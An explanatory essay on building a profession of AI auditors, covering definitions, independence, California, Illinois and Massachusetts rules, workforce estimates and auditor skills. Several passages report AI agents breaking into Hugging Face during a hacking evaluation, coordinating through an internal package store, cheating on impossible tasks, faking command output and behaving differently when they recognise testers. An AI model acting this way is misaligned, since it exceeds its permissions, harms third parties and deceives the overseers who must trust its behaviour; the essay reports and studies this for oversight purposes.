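# Building a profession of AI auditors and evaluators

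## What AI auditors do and what their field lacks

An AI audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, usually by someone who can see information that the public can't. In 2026, AI auditors work in cybersecurity assessment firms, standards bodies, universities and small non-profit laboratories. They share no licence or course of training, and they agree only loosely on what the job is. Legislators and AI companies still want them to vouch for the world's most capable AI systems, so the practical problem is how to turn this scattered trade into a profession.

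Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A company that builds such systems is a frontier developer. The paper sets out a detailed plan for auditing these companies, though several of its authors work for organisations whose main work is testing AI systems and which would presumably gain from demand for audits.

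### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An AI evaluation is a test or experiment that measures what a system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce published an evaluation that gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that users who seemed to work at an AI company got more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning behind them. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so testers have a harder time noticing that a model is responding to them differently.

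An evaluation like this produces a measurement, but an audit also needs a standard to compare it with. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, as an early legal driver of the field. For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates the share that the software selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city's rules prescribe this calculation but set no ratio that counts as a fail.

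A frontier audit would be a much bigger undertaking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only in-house, because a model can do damage without reaching a customer. Besides test results, auditors would need governance records, staff interviews and some access to the model's internals.

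Audits are one kind of AI assurance, which covers services that measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three such services that the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched in October 2026. BSI will test finished chatbots for answer correctness and factual consistency, which is an evaluation. It will assess how a company manages the risks of a particular product and issue a certificate if the company does well, which is close to an audit. It will also help makers of high-risk biometric systems prepare for the formal assessment that EU law requires. BSI can't yet perform that assessment itself because it is still seeking official designation.

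Practitioners don't keep to these definitions. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, and several with a background in financial services objected to casual use of the word "audit", which has a regulatory meaning in that industry. Others were happy to use it as shorthand with clients. A company that orders an "AI audit" therefore can't tell from the name what it will get. Job titles are used just as loosely, but one workable division is that an evaluator runs tests, an auditor judges claims and practices against a standard, and an inspector does either with powers that a state or treaty grants.

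### Who checks, and who vouches for the checker

When a developer tests its own model, the work is first-party. When a customer tests it, as a bank might before buying it, the work is usually called second-party. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer.

Groves and colleagues instead classify an outside assessor as a second party if it has a contract with the company under review, and as a third party only if it does not. This distinction matters for frontier AI because developers that give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so under bespoke contracts, as Brundage and colleagues note, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Under the stricter definition, much of what companies describe as third-party testing would not count as third-party.

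The broader definition doesn't specify who pays auditors or who appoints them, though these probably indicate independence better than the label does. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's 2026 auditor laws, said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and she has a bill to defend, but the incentive she describes is easy to believe.

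Three more terms describe ways of vouching for an assessor. Certification of persons is a formal statement that an individual has shown the competence a scheme requires. Accreditation is a statement by an authorised body that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. Registration is entry on an official list, which may or may not require proof of competence.

Companies as well as people can be certified, and accreditation is a check on the bodies that certify them. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Under this arrangement, neither UKAS nor the certification bodies give individual auditors a credential they could take to another employer.

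Registration varies more from place to place. Under California's AB 1405, an audit firm files its name, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a written operating procedure, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), professional registration is far more demanding, because an authority assesses a person's skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, as in dentistry and law.

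### The parts of a profession

Sociologists have asked for a long time what separates a profession from a line of work. Groves and colleagues, drawing on a 1964 article by Harold Wilensky, mention a full-time workforce, professional associations, specialised education, codes of conduct and legal safeguards such as licences. For a job whose whole product is a trustworthy judgement, it helps to break this down further into eight parts. AI auditing stands as follows on each:

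- A defined task: several groups have written definitions, but Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities behind the word "assurance", and Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier system.
- Entry requirements: the field has none in common, and the UK government found it unclear what combination of skills the work calls for.
- A curriculum: there is no shared one, and UK providers train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use to auditors.
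- An examination: certificates exist, but in September 2025 the UK government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.
- Supervised practice: newcomers may get it from a good employer, but the field has no common period of supervised work that they must finish before signing a finding.
- A code of conduct: a voluntary British code is on the way, and individual organisations have their own rules, but no single code binds AI auditors generally.
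- A body that can remove people: AI auditing has no equivalent of a medical council that can strike off an individual, although Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.
- A career path: the UK government found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing, even for people with neighbouring skills in cybersecurity, data science or internal audit.

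The field does have competent people. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies. But outsiders lack a way to tell a practitioner with that kind of experience from someone who has only just adopted the title. The interviewees in *Going pro?* also agreed on the broad knowledge the work requires, namely technical fluency, law and policy, and risk management. They doubted that one person would have all of it in depth, and preferred teams of specialists. They disagreed about how an assessor should apply that knowledge to a particular system, which is roughly the level of detail needed to write exam questions.

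Nuclear safeguards inspection has most of what AI auditing lacks. *Safeguards* (2022), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to bring safeguards agreements with the agency into force. Inspectors therefore know that they have to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Recruits arrive with a relevant degree and years of experience. IAEA (2001) describes a common ten-week course, followed by a practice inspection at a reactor and then fieldwork alongside more experienced inspectors. The initial training had grown to six months by the time of the IAEA's vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025).

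### How outside evaluators became a policy demand

The first audits to attract legislation tested ordinary commercial software, particularly hiring tools, for bias. For this narrow task, the auditor applied a formula to the software's decisions and some demographic data, and did not have to assess whether the software could help someone attack a power grid.

Some frontier AI developers have let outsiders test their models before release. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues cite this as evidence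 that outside assessment does some good. It shows that outsiders can find problems, but it is weaker evidence of how they would fare with an unwilling company, since these developers had agreed to the testing.

Events in 2026 made the arrangement look weak. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) put the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. Other incidents involved business and government websites. Because the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, the competence of the people who design and run tests became a safety question.

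California's governor signed the two auditor laws on September 9. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but could not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that this right to redact is enough on its own to make the arrangement fail on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expects evaluators who share an office with the staff to adopt the company's outlook. Both objections concern the evaluators' independence. Better training alone wouldn't resolve them, but a code of conduct and a body to enforce it might help.

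Support still spread quickly. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September in favour of standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

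By November, audit firms were complaining of a gap in the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a giant loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor made the related argument that careful firms need protection from careless ones that undercut them. Both work in the audit business and would benefit from rules that keep competitors out. They may still be right, because buyers who can't judge quality tend to choose on price.

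### Which part comes first

Some of the missing parts depend on others. Examiners need a syllabus, and writing the syllabus requires a description of the job. A disciplinary body needs rules to enforce. Supervised practice is the hardest to arrange because it requires qualified supervisors, and the first recruits will have few.

Governments have nonetheless chosen different first steps. The UK government thinks it is too early to set up a regulated professional body. It has asked a consortium to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work towards certifying or registering individuals once those exist. By June 2026 the consortium had assigned its roles, with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leading on professionalisation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. California began by legislating for a register and a voluntary tier of state-recognised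 verification organisations. Nine days after signing the laws, the governor convened experts to advise on questions including whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and a supervisory body, along with rapid growth in the number of audit providers.

Each approach could go wrong. Britain may finish its framework after the important audits have taken place. An early register may give official standing to firms whose quality nobody has checked. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also warns in the Jefferson Public Radio report that companies facing a legal requirement tend to do the minimum. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that early certification would make practice consistent enough to raise its quality.

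The disagreement is partly about time. The companies have already made their pledges, and the systems auditors would examine change from month to month. If frontier systems changed slowly, the British sequence would be hard to fault. The nuclear inspectorate shows that a common course followed by supervised fieldwork can produce usable inspectors. It is still unclear in what order the missing parts can be built, and how quickly.

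## How many auditors are needed and how many exist

The number of auditors needed depends mostly on how many AI models they have to examine, and how thoroughly. The laws and pledges of 2026 differ widely on both. If auditors only had to check once a year that eight frontier developers were keeping their own promises, about 20 people might be enough. Regular testing of every major model could take several hundred. METR, the best-known evaluation group, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

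### What legislators want

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The act requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Tam, a lawyer, writes in *United States*, a survey of the new rules, that the audits start in 2028.

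Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, calls the Illinois requirement fairly light because the auditor measures each company against its own promises. Comparing a long safety document with what the company did all year can still be tedious. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the promises would prevent a catastrophe, and has little to check if the company doesn't promise much.

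A section of the Mass Wins Act, a bill in Massachusetts, would demand much more, adding independent evaluations of models for catastrophic risk about every four months to the annual compliance audit. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do this work. Several US bills use that name for bodies that a government recognises to assess AI developers. The IVOs would get early access to models and could question the company and recommend changes. Ben Snyder of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Irwin that the bill is stronger than any existing AI safety regulation. OpenAI has objected that it would cause confusion, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

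The Massachusetts bill had not passed when Irwin wrote on November 13. It was in conference, where six legislators reconcile the House and Senate versions. July 31 used to be the effective deadline for such bills, but new rules let legislators hold formal sessions on them after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The strictest of the state proposals could therefore still pass, but it is too uncertain to plan a workforce around.

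Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the bill, auditors would judge whether the largest developers' practices for monitoring and reducing risk are good enough, which takes more expertise than checking compliance. OpenAI supports the bill, but Irwin reports that it is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Tam found that no federal proposal for mandatory audits had become law as of late November.

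Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill but haven't released the text. Jacobs told Irwin that it would include a transition period in which the government does some assessments while IVOs build capacity. It is the only one of these proposals whose sponsors have publicly described a plan for the shortage.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each covered developer and would have 72 hours to report certain kinds of imminent risk. The bill would also override some state rules on outside evaluation, which affects how many auditors are needed. If Illinois, Massachusetts and Washington each required a separate audit, the same developer could need three teams a year to answer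 similar questions.

Other states are at earlier stages. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, so a bill could follow in early 2027. California has passed laws on registering and recognising auditors. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. The one-page White House accord gives little idea of how many outside auditors it would require.

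### What the companies have started

The pledges have put people to work sooner than the laws have. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive the kind of access Amodei proposed in September. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

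Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need permission to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that its evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. This makes the shortage of auditors harder to fix, because a new firm with equally able staff wouldn't have the reputation that makes such a report worth reading.

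OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figure, six people for four months inside OpenAI. The six will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, in training, testing and internal use. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and both organisations intend a second assignment of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

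Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised access like an employee's, and critics say the company hasn't delivered it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they talk to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which an Illinois auditor would have to do. The 2028 requirement would add to the work these groups already do.

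### Who can do the work now

METR has grown but is still small. It had 35 people in early August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. By October its website listed fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026). Not all of them can be evaluators, since METR also needs managers, recruiters and people to run its computers.

METR's income has grown much faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger but is limited by the supply of talent. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time.

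Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. This is the best sign so far that an evaluation business can expand quickly. But Vals AI mainly builds benchmarks that measure how well models do industry-specific tasks, and a team that is good at this may not know how to investigate a developer's safety practices.

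CNBC describes Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups too. Apollo's six people at OpenAI can't easily take on another developer until their four months are up. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, designs standards but does not conduct audits, so it doesn't add to the number of working auditors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years.

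METR and Vals AI together have at most about 80 people, counting everyone on the payroll. Larger firms could add to this number. Anthropic is bringing in and paying for staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Governments also have institutes that test frontier models. But the organisations that come up repeatedly in public discussion have few staff between them, and METR is working for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

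The UK government counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees. Much of their work isn't auditing, and developers and users of AI do some of it on their own systems. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The government roadmap that gives these figures also cites an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the total seems to depend a good deal on what is counted.

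Even the independent firms would struggle to redeploy their staff. They told the government that they have trouble finding people with all the skills needed to assess ordinary AI systems, and that customers often don't give them enough information. An assessor who checks a bank's lending software for bias has learned useful habits, but has probably never had to work out whether a model is behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested.

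Pay is further evidence that most of the 12,500 workers in the British market do a different job from the one METR is trying to fill. The market produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, or about £81,000 per worker. Gross value added is roughly a business's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Wages come out of it, so average pay can't be much higher than £81,000. METR's best-paid vacancies offered several times as much.

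### A worked estimate

A simple formula turns these requirements into a number of people:

people = D × (A + M × F × E) ÷ W

D is the number of developers, and A is the work in one annual audit, measured in person-weeks (one person working for one week). M is the number of models per developer that must be evaluated, F is the number of evaluations per model each year, and E is the person-weeks one evaluation takes. W is the number of weeks a year one person can spend on assessments.

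Suppose there are eight developers. Each needs one audit a year, which takes six people 12 weeks, or 72 person-weeks. Each also has one model that needs three evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes eight people five weeks, or 40 person-weeks. One developer needs 72 + 3 × 40 = 192 person-weeks a year, and eight need 1,536. If an auditor can give 30 weeks a year to this work, with the rest going to holidays, training, research and gaps between assignments, the work requires about 51 people. With four models per developer, it requires about 147.

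Most of these inputs are assumptions, but some are based on what legislators and evaluators have done. The figure of three evaluations a year comes from the Massachusetts interval of about four months. The team size of six matches METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. Six companies signed the White House accord, which suggests that eight developers is about the right order of magnitude. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

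The Apollo pilot also suggests that the first estimate of the size of an evaluation is too low. Six people working for four months (about 17 weeks) is 102 person-weeks, and Apollo is looking at only one family of risks. A full catastrophic-risk evaluation would also have to cover others, such as help with biological weapons. But a pilot is slow because people are working out the method as they go, and the team should be able to reuse much of its work the next time.

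There is less evidence about audits. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers investigating OpenAI spent six days on site, or 18 person-days, not counting work elsewhere. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A 12-week audit of a whole company doesn't seem excessive, given that this inquiry covered a single incident.

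The table gives the results for eight developers and 30 working weeks.

| Requirement | Person-weeks a year | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual audit only | 576 | 19 |
| Annual audit and three evaluations of one model | 1,536 | 51 |
| Six evaluators on site all year, with no separate audit | 2,496 | 83 |
| Annual audit and three evaluations of one model, each as large as Apollo's pilot | 3,024 | 101 |
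| Annual audit and three evaluations of each of four models | 4,416 | 147 |
| The same four models, with evaluations as large as Apollo's pilot | 10,368 | 346 |

The total of 51 people depends most on the number of models. Going from one model to four adds 96 people. The size of an evaluation has the second-largest effect, and using Apollo's figure nearly doubles the total. Doubling the length of the annual audit adds only 19 people. With 12 developers instead of eight, the total would be 77. If auditors could spend 40 weeks a year on assessments, it would fall to 38.

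A legislature can therefore considerably change the number of auditors needed by defining what counts as a separate model. Developers release large and small versions, update them, and keep some for internal use. If every version needs its own evaluation, demand for auditors grows with each release. The estimate of 147 is probably too high, because related models can share many tests. If each model after the first took half as much work, four models per developer would require about 99 people.

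The formula leaves out some things that would raise the numbers. It doesn't count anyone who supervises the auditors, and it assumes that every government accepts the same audit. Each extra regime with its own annual audit would add about 19 people. The formula also covers only the risks that current proposals emphasise. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote *Going pro?*, also co-wrote a paper in September which noted that industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An audit that included those harms would need more time and different specialists.

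Money is a smaller obstacle than the salaries suggest. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per employee per year. At that rate, 147 auditors would cost about $68 million a year, slightly less than METR raised in commitments in six months. Technical auditors may cost more than think tank staff, since METR's top salary alone exceeds $464,000, but even double that $68 million total would be small compared with the budgets of the companies they audit.

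Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, nonetheless told CNBC that the problem is money. He and Barnes are probably talking about different organisations. METR can operate on donations, and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. A new audit firm usually can't, so it needs customers. The obvious ones are the developers, and relying on them creates the conflict of interest that Bauer-Kahan described. Anthropic itself says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

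### Can the field grow fast enough?

Kevin Frazier, who teaches at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks the shortage is severe. He told Irwin that very few people both ask the relevant technical and governance questions and can answer them. The developers compete for the same people and can outbid most evaluators. Better funding helps METR make offers, but hiring a researcher from another evaluation group doesn't add anyone to the field.

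Rules on independence shrink the pool further. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. These precautions are reasonable, but they most affect former employees of the developers, who know best how the systems work and where to look for problems. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. If a government refused to recognise those groups, the supply of evaluators would shrink again.

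Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people are too few. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, he points out, get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Others in the same article were much more enthusiastic about METR's access, but better access makes the problem Krell describes worse because it gives the team more to read. If he is right, the table's figure of 83 people for permanent teams of six is too low.

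AVERI's staff are more hopeful. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told Irwin that continuous auditing is very demanding but that she doesn't expect it to be insurmountable with a concerted effort. Brundage, like the people interviewed for *Going pro?*, prefers mixed teams, and told Kahn he would draw them from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. AVERI exists to promote audits, so its optimism is unsurprising, but the argument for mixed teams is a good one.

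If two people in a team of six must be specialists in frontier AI and the other four can come from neighbouring professions, the 51 people would include 17 specialists and the 147 would include 49. With evaluations the size of Apollo's, four models per developer would still take about 115 specialists. The lower figures look achievable within a few years, even if the specialists keep some time for research. The highest would require more specialists than the total staff of METR and Vals AI.

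How much mixed teams help will depend on the task. Much of the work in an Illinois-type compliance audit is tracing records, interviewing staff and checking who has access to what, which accountants and security assessors already do in other industries. They are less able to replace specialists in catastrophic-risk evaluations, where someone has to design the tests and recognise when a model's good result is misleading. A one-third share of specialists might therefore be more than audits need but too low for evaluations. The Massachusetts bill would create demand mainly for evaluations.

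Phasing in the requirements could make them easier to staff. Illinois leaves more than a year before its audits begin, and by the formula they would need 19 people, perhaps six or seven of them specialists. Legislators could then add evaluations of one model per developer and extend the requirement to others as teams gain experience. Vals AI's growth suggests that a small organisation can multiply its staff within a year when it has money and orders. Setting a fixed date for the first evaluations would also give accounting and consulting firms a reason to hire in advance.

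During such a transition, though, some frontier models would go without a full independent evaluation. Under the plan Jacobs described, the government would cover part of this gap. This would help if the government can recruit people whom private evaluators can't, such as security-cleared staff from other agencies. If it recruits from METR and Apollo, the shortage would mostly move from one employer to another.

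## What an AI auditor must be able to do

An auditor of a frontier developer has to choose the right questions, obtain the evidence, run tests, read company records, question staff and write a report that outsiders can rely on. Few people can do all of this well, so a team's mix of skills matters as much as its size.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how such work is done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They were investigating the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had coordinated by turning an internal store of software packages into a message board. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model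 use for the investigation. An investigation of one incident is narrower than an audit, but the three had to do many of the same things.

### Choosing the questions and getting access

Scoping an audit means deciding which claims, systems and dates it will cover. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. They left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and everything after July 13, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued past that date. Someone who read only the answers could understand the attack fairly well without knowing whether OpenAI could stop another one.

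Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while an internal model has much broader permissions, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. A company might also protect its public service well but leave the files that contain the model exposed. To avoid these mistakes, whoever sets the audit's scope needs to know which models the developer has, what its computers are doing and who makes the decisions.

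Auditors also need a broad idea of harm. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and her co-authors argue that New York City's law on hiring software was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A team of only cybersecurity and biology experts could easily take too narrow a view of the harms a frontier model might cause. For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with national security expertise, with groups that know about civil and political rights, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

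Negotiating access takes legal skill and enough technical knowledge to ask for the right things. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, says that companies may consider an assessor's qualifications when deciding how early and how deeply to involve that assessor. An inexperienced team may therefore never see the evidence it would need to show its competence.

METR's team began with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts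 covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search like the one the team had proposed. A lawyer could have drafted the request for more data but probably wouldn't have known how to show that the first set was inadequate.

Some kinds of access are harder to get. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test a model without its guardrails, to see what it could do if the guardrails failed. They also want the tests to run where the developer can't watch, because a company that knows the tests can prepare its next model for them. METR's team couldn't query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

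### Designing tests and checking the results

A test designer has to write software, plan experiments and get a model to perform as well as it can, and also needs to know the subject being tested. A security expert can tell whether a model's attack would work on a real system, and a biologist can tell whether its laboratory advice is any good. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), such specialised knowledge helps outside evaluators find new ways to probe a system and measure its risks more precisely.

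Each task in ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, required an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and some of them discovered that they could communicate through the package store. A test designer therefore has to check that the tasks are possible, and know enough security engineering to keep the agents contained when some aren't.

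Even a well-designed test can give misleading results. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about how a model behaves outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a model to a complete system adds sources of variation, and moving to several agents working together adds more. Auditors therefore need statistics to check a result, and some imagination to think of how it could be wrong.

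METR's team had to do a good deal of this checking. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. They also repeated their tracing exercise with the larger set of transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent that had probably written them.

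Auditors increasingly need to supervise AI as well as test it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the team's analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set for behaviour such as deceiving humans, but had no time to read much of the final analysis from three of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They still think they couldn't have done the work in six days without it.

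### Reading records and questioning staff

An auditor can use a developer's records to check whether it does what it says it does. Brundage and colleagues list release checklists, logs of concerns that staff have raised with managers, and minutes of decisions among the documents an auditor should read. An internal auditor from a bank would know how to follow a decision through these records, but might not notice that an important test was missing. Reviewing security records takes different expertise, because someone has to work out whether an intruder or an employee could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model elsewhere without safeguards. METR's investigation is little help with this part of the job because OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope.

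Some of the work can follow a set method. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) provides an interview protocol, a template for the final report and a "maturity matrix" for grading how well established a company's practices are. Tools like these should make inexperienced auditors more consistent. They are less useful when an interviewee evades a question and the auditor has to decide what to ask next.

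METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. An auditor would also interview people in policy, security and product teams about how they make decisions in practice. The interviewer has to understand technical answers, notice when they conflict with the records and know what staff are allowed to say.

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. An auditor can't settle the dispute, but can insist on written terms that protect staff who answer questions, and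 refuse to start interviews without them.

### Judging the evidence and reporting it

Auditors have to say how much their evidence supports. METR's team found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of a command. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed the faking entirely, and a less careful investigator might then have reported that the records were sound. Auditors need to distinguish "we found no evidence of tampering" from "nobody tampered", even when a client would much prefer the second.

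To judge a company, an auditor also needs a standard to judge it against, and often some knowledge of the law. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that evaluation should be ongoing and grounded in law, not occasional or purely technical. If a law requires "reasonable" precautions, for instance, a test score alone can't show whether the developer took them.

METR's investigation did not try to answer some of the most important questions: how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's earlier outline of a fuller inquiry, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry would need people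 who understand reinforcement learning in detail and a developer willing to show them how it trains its models.

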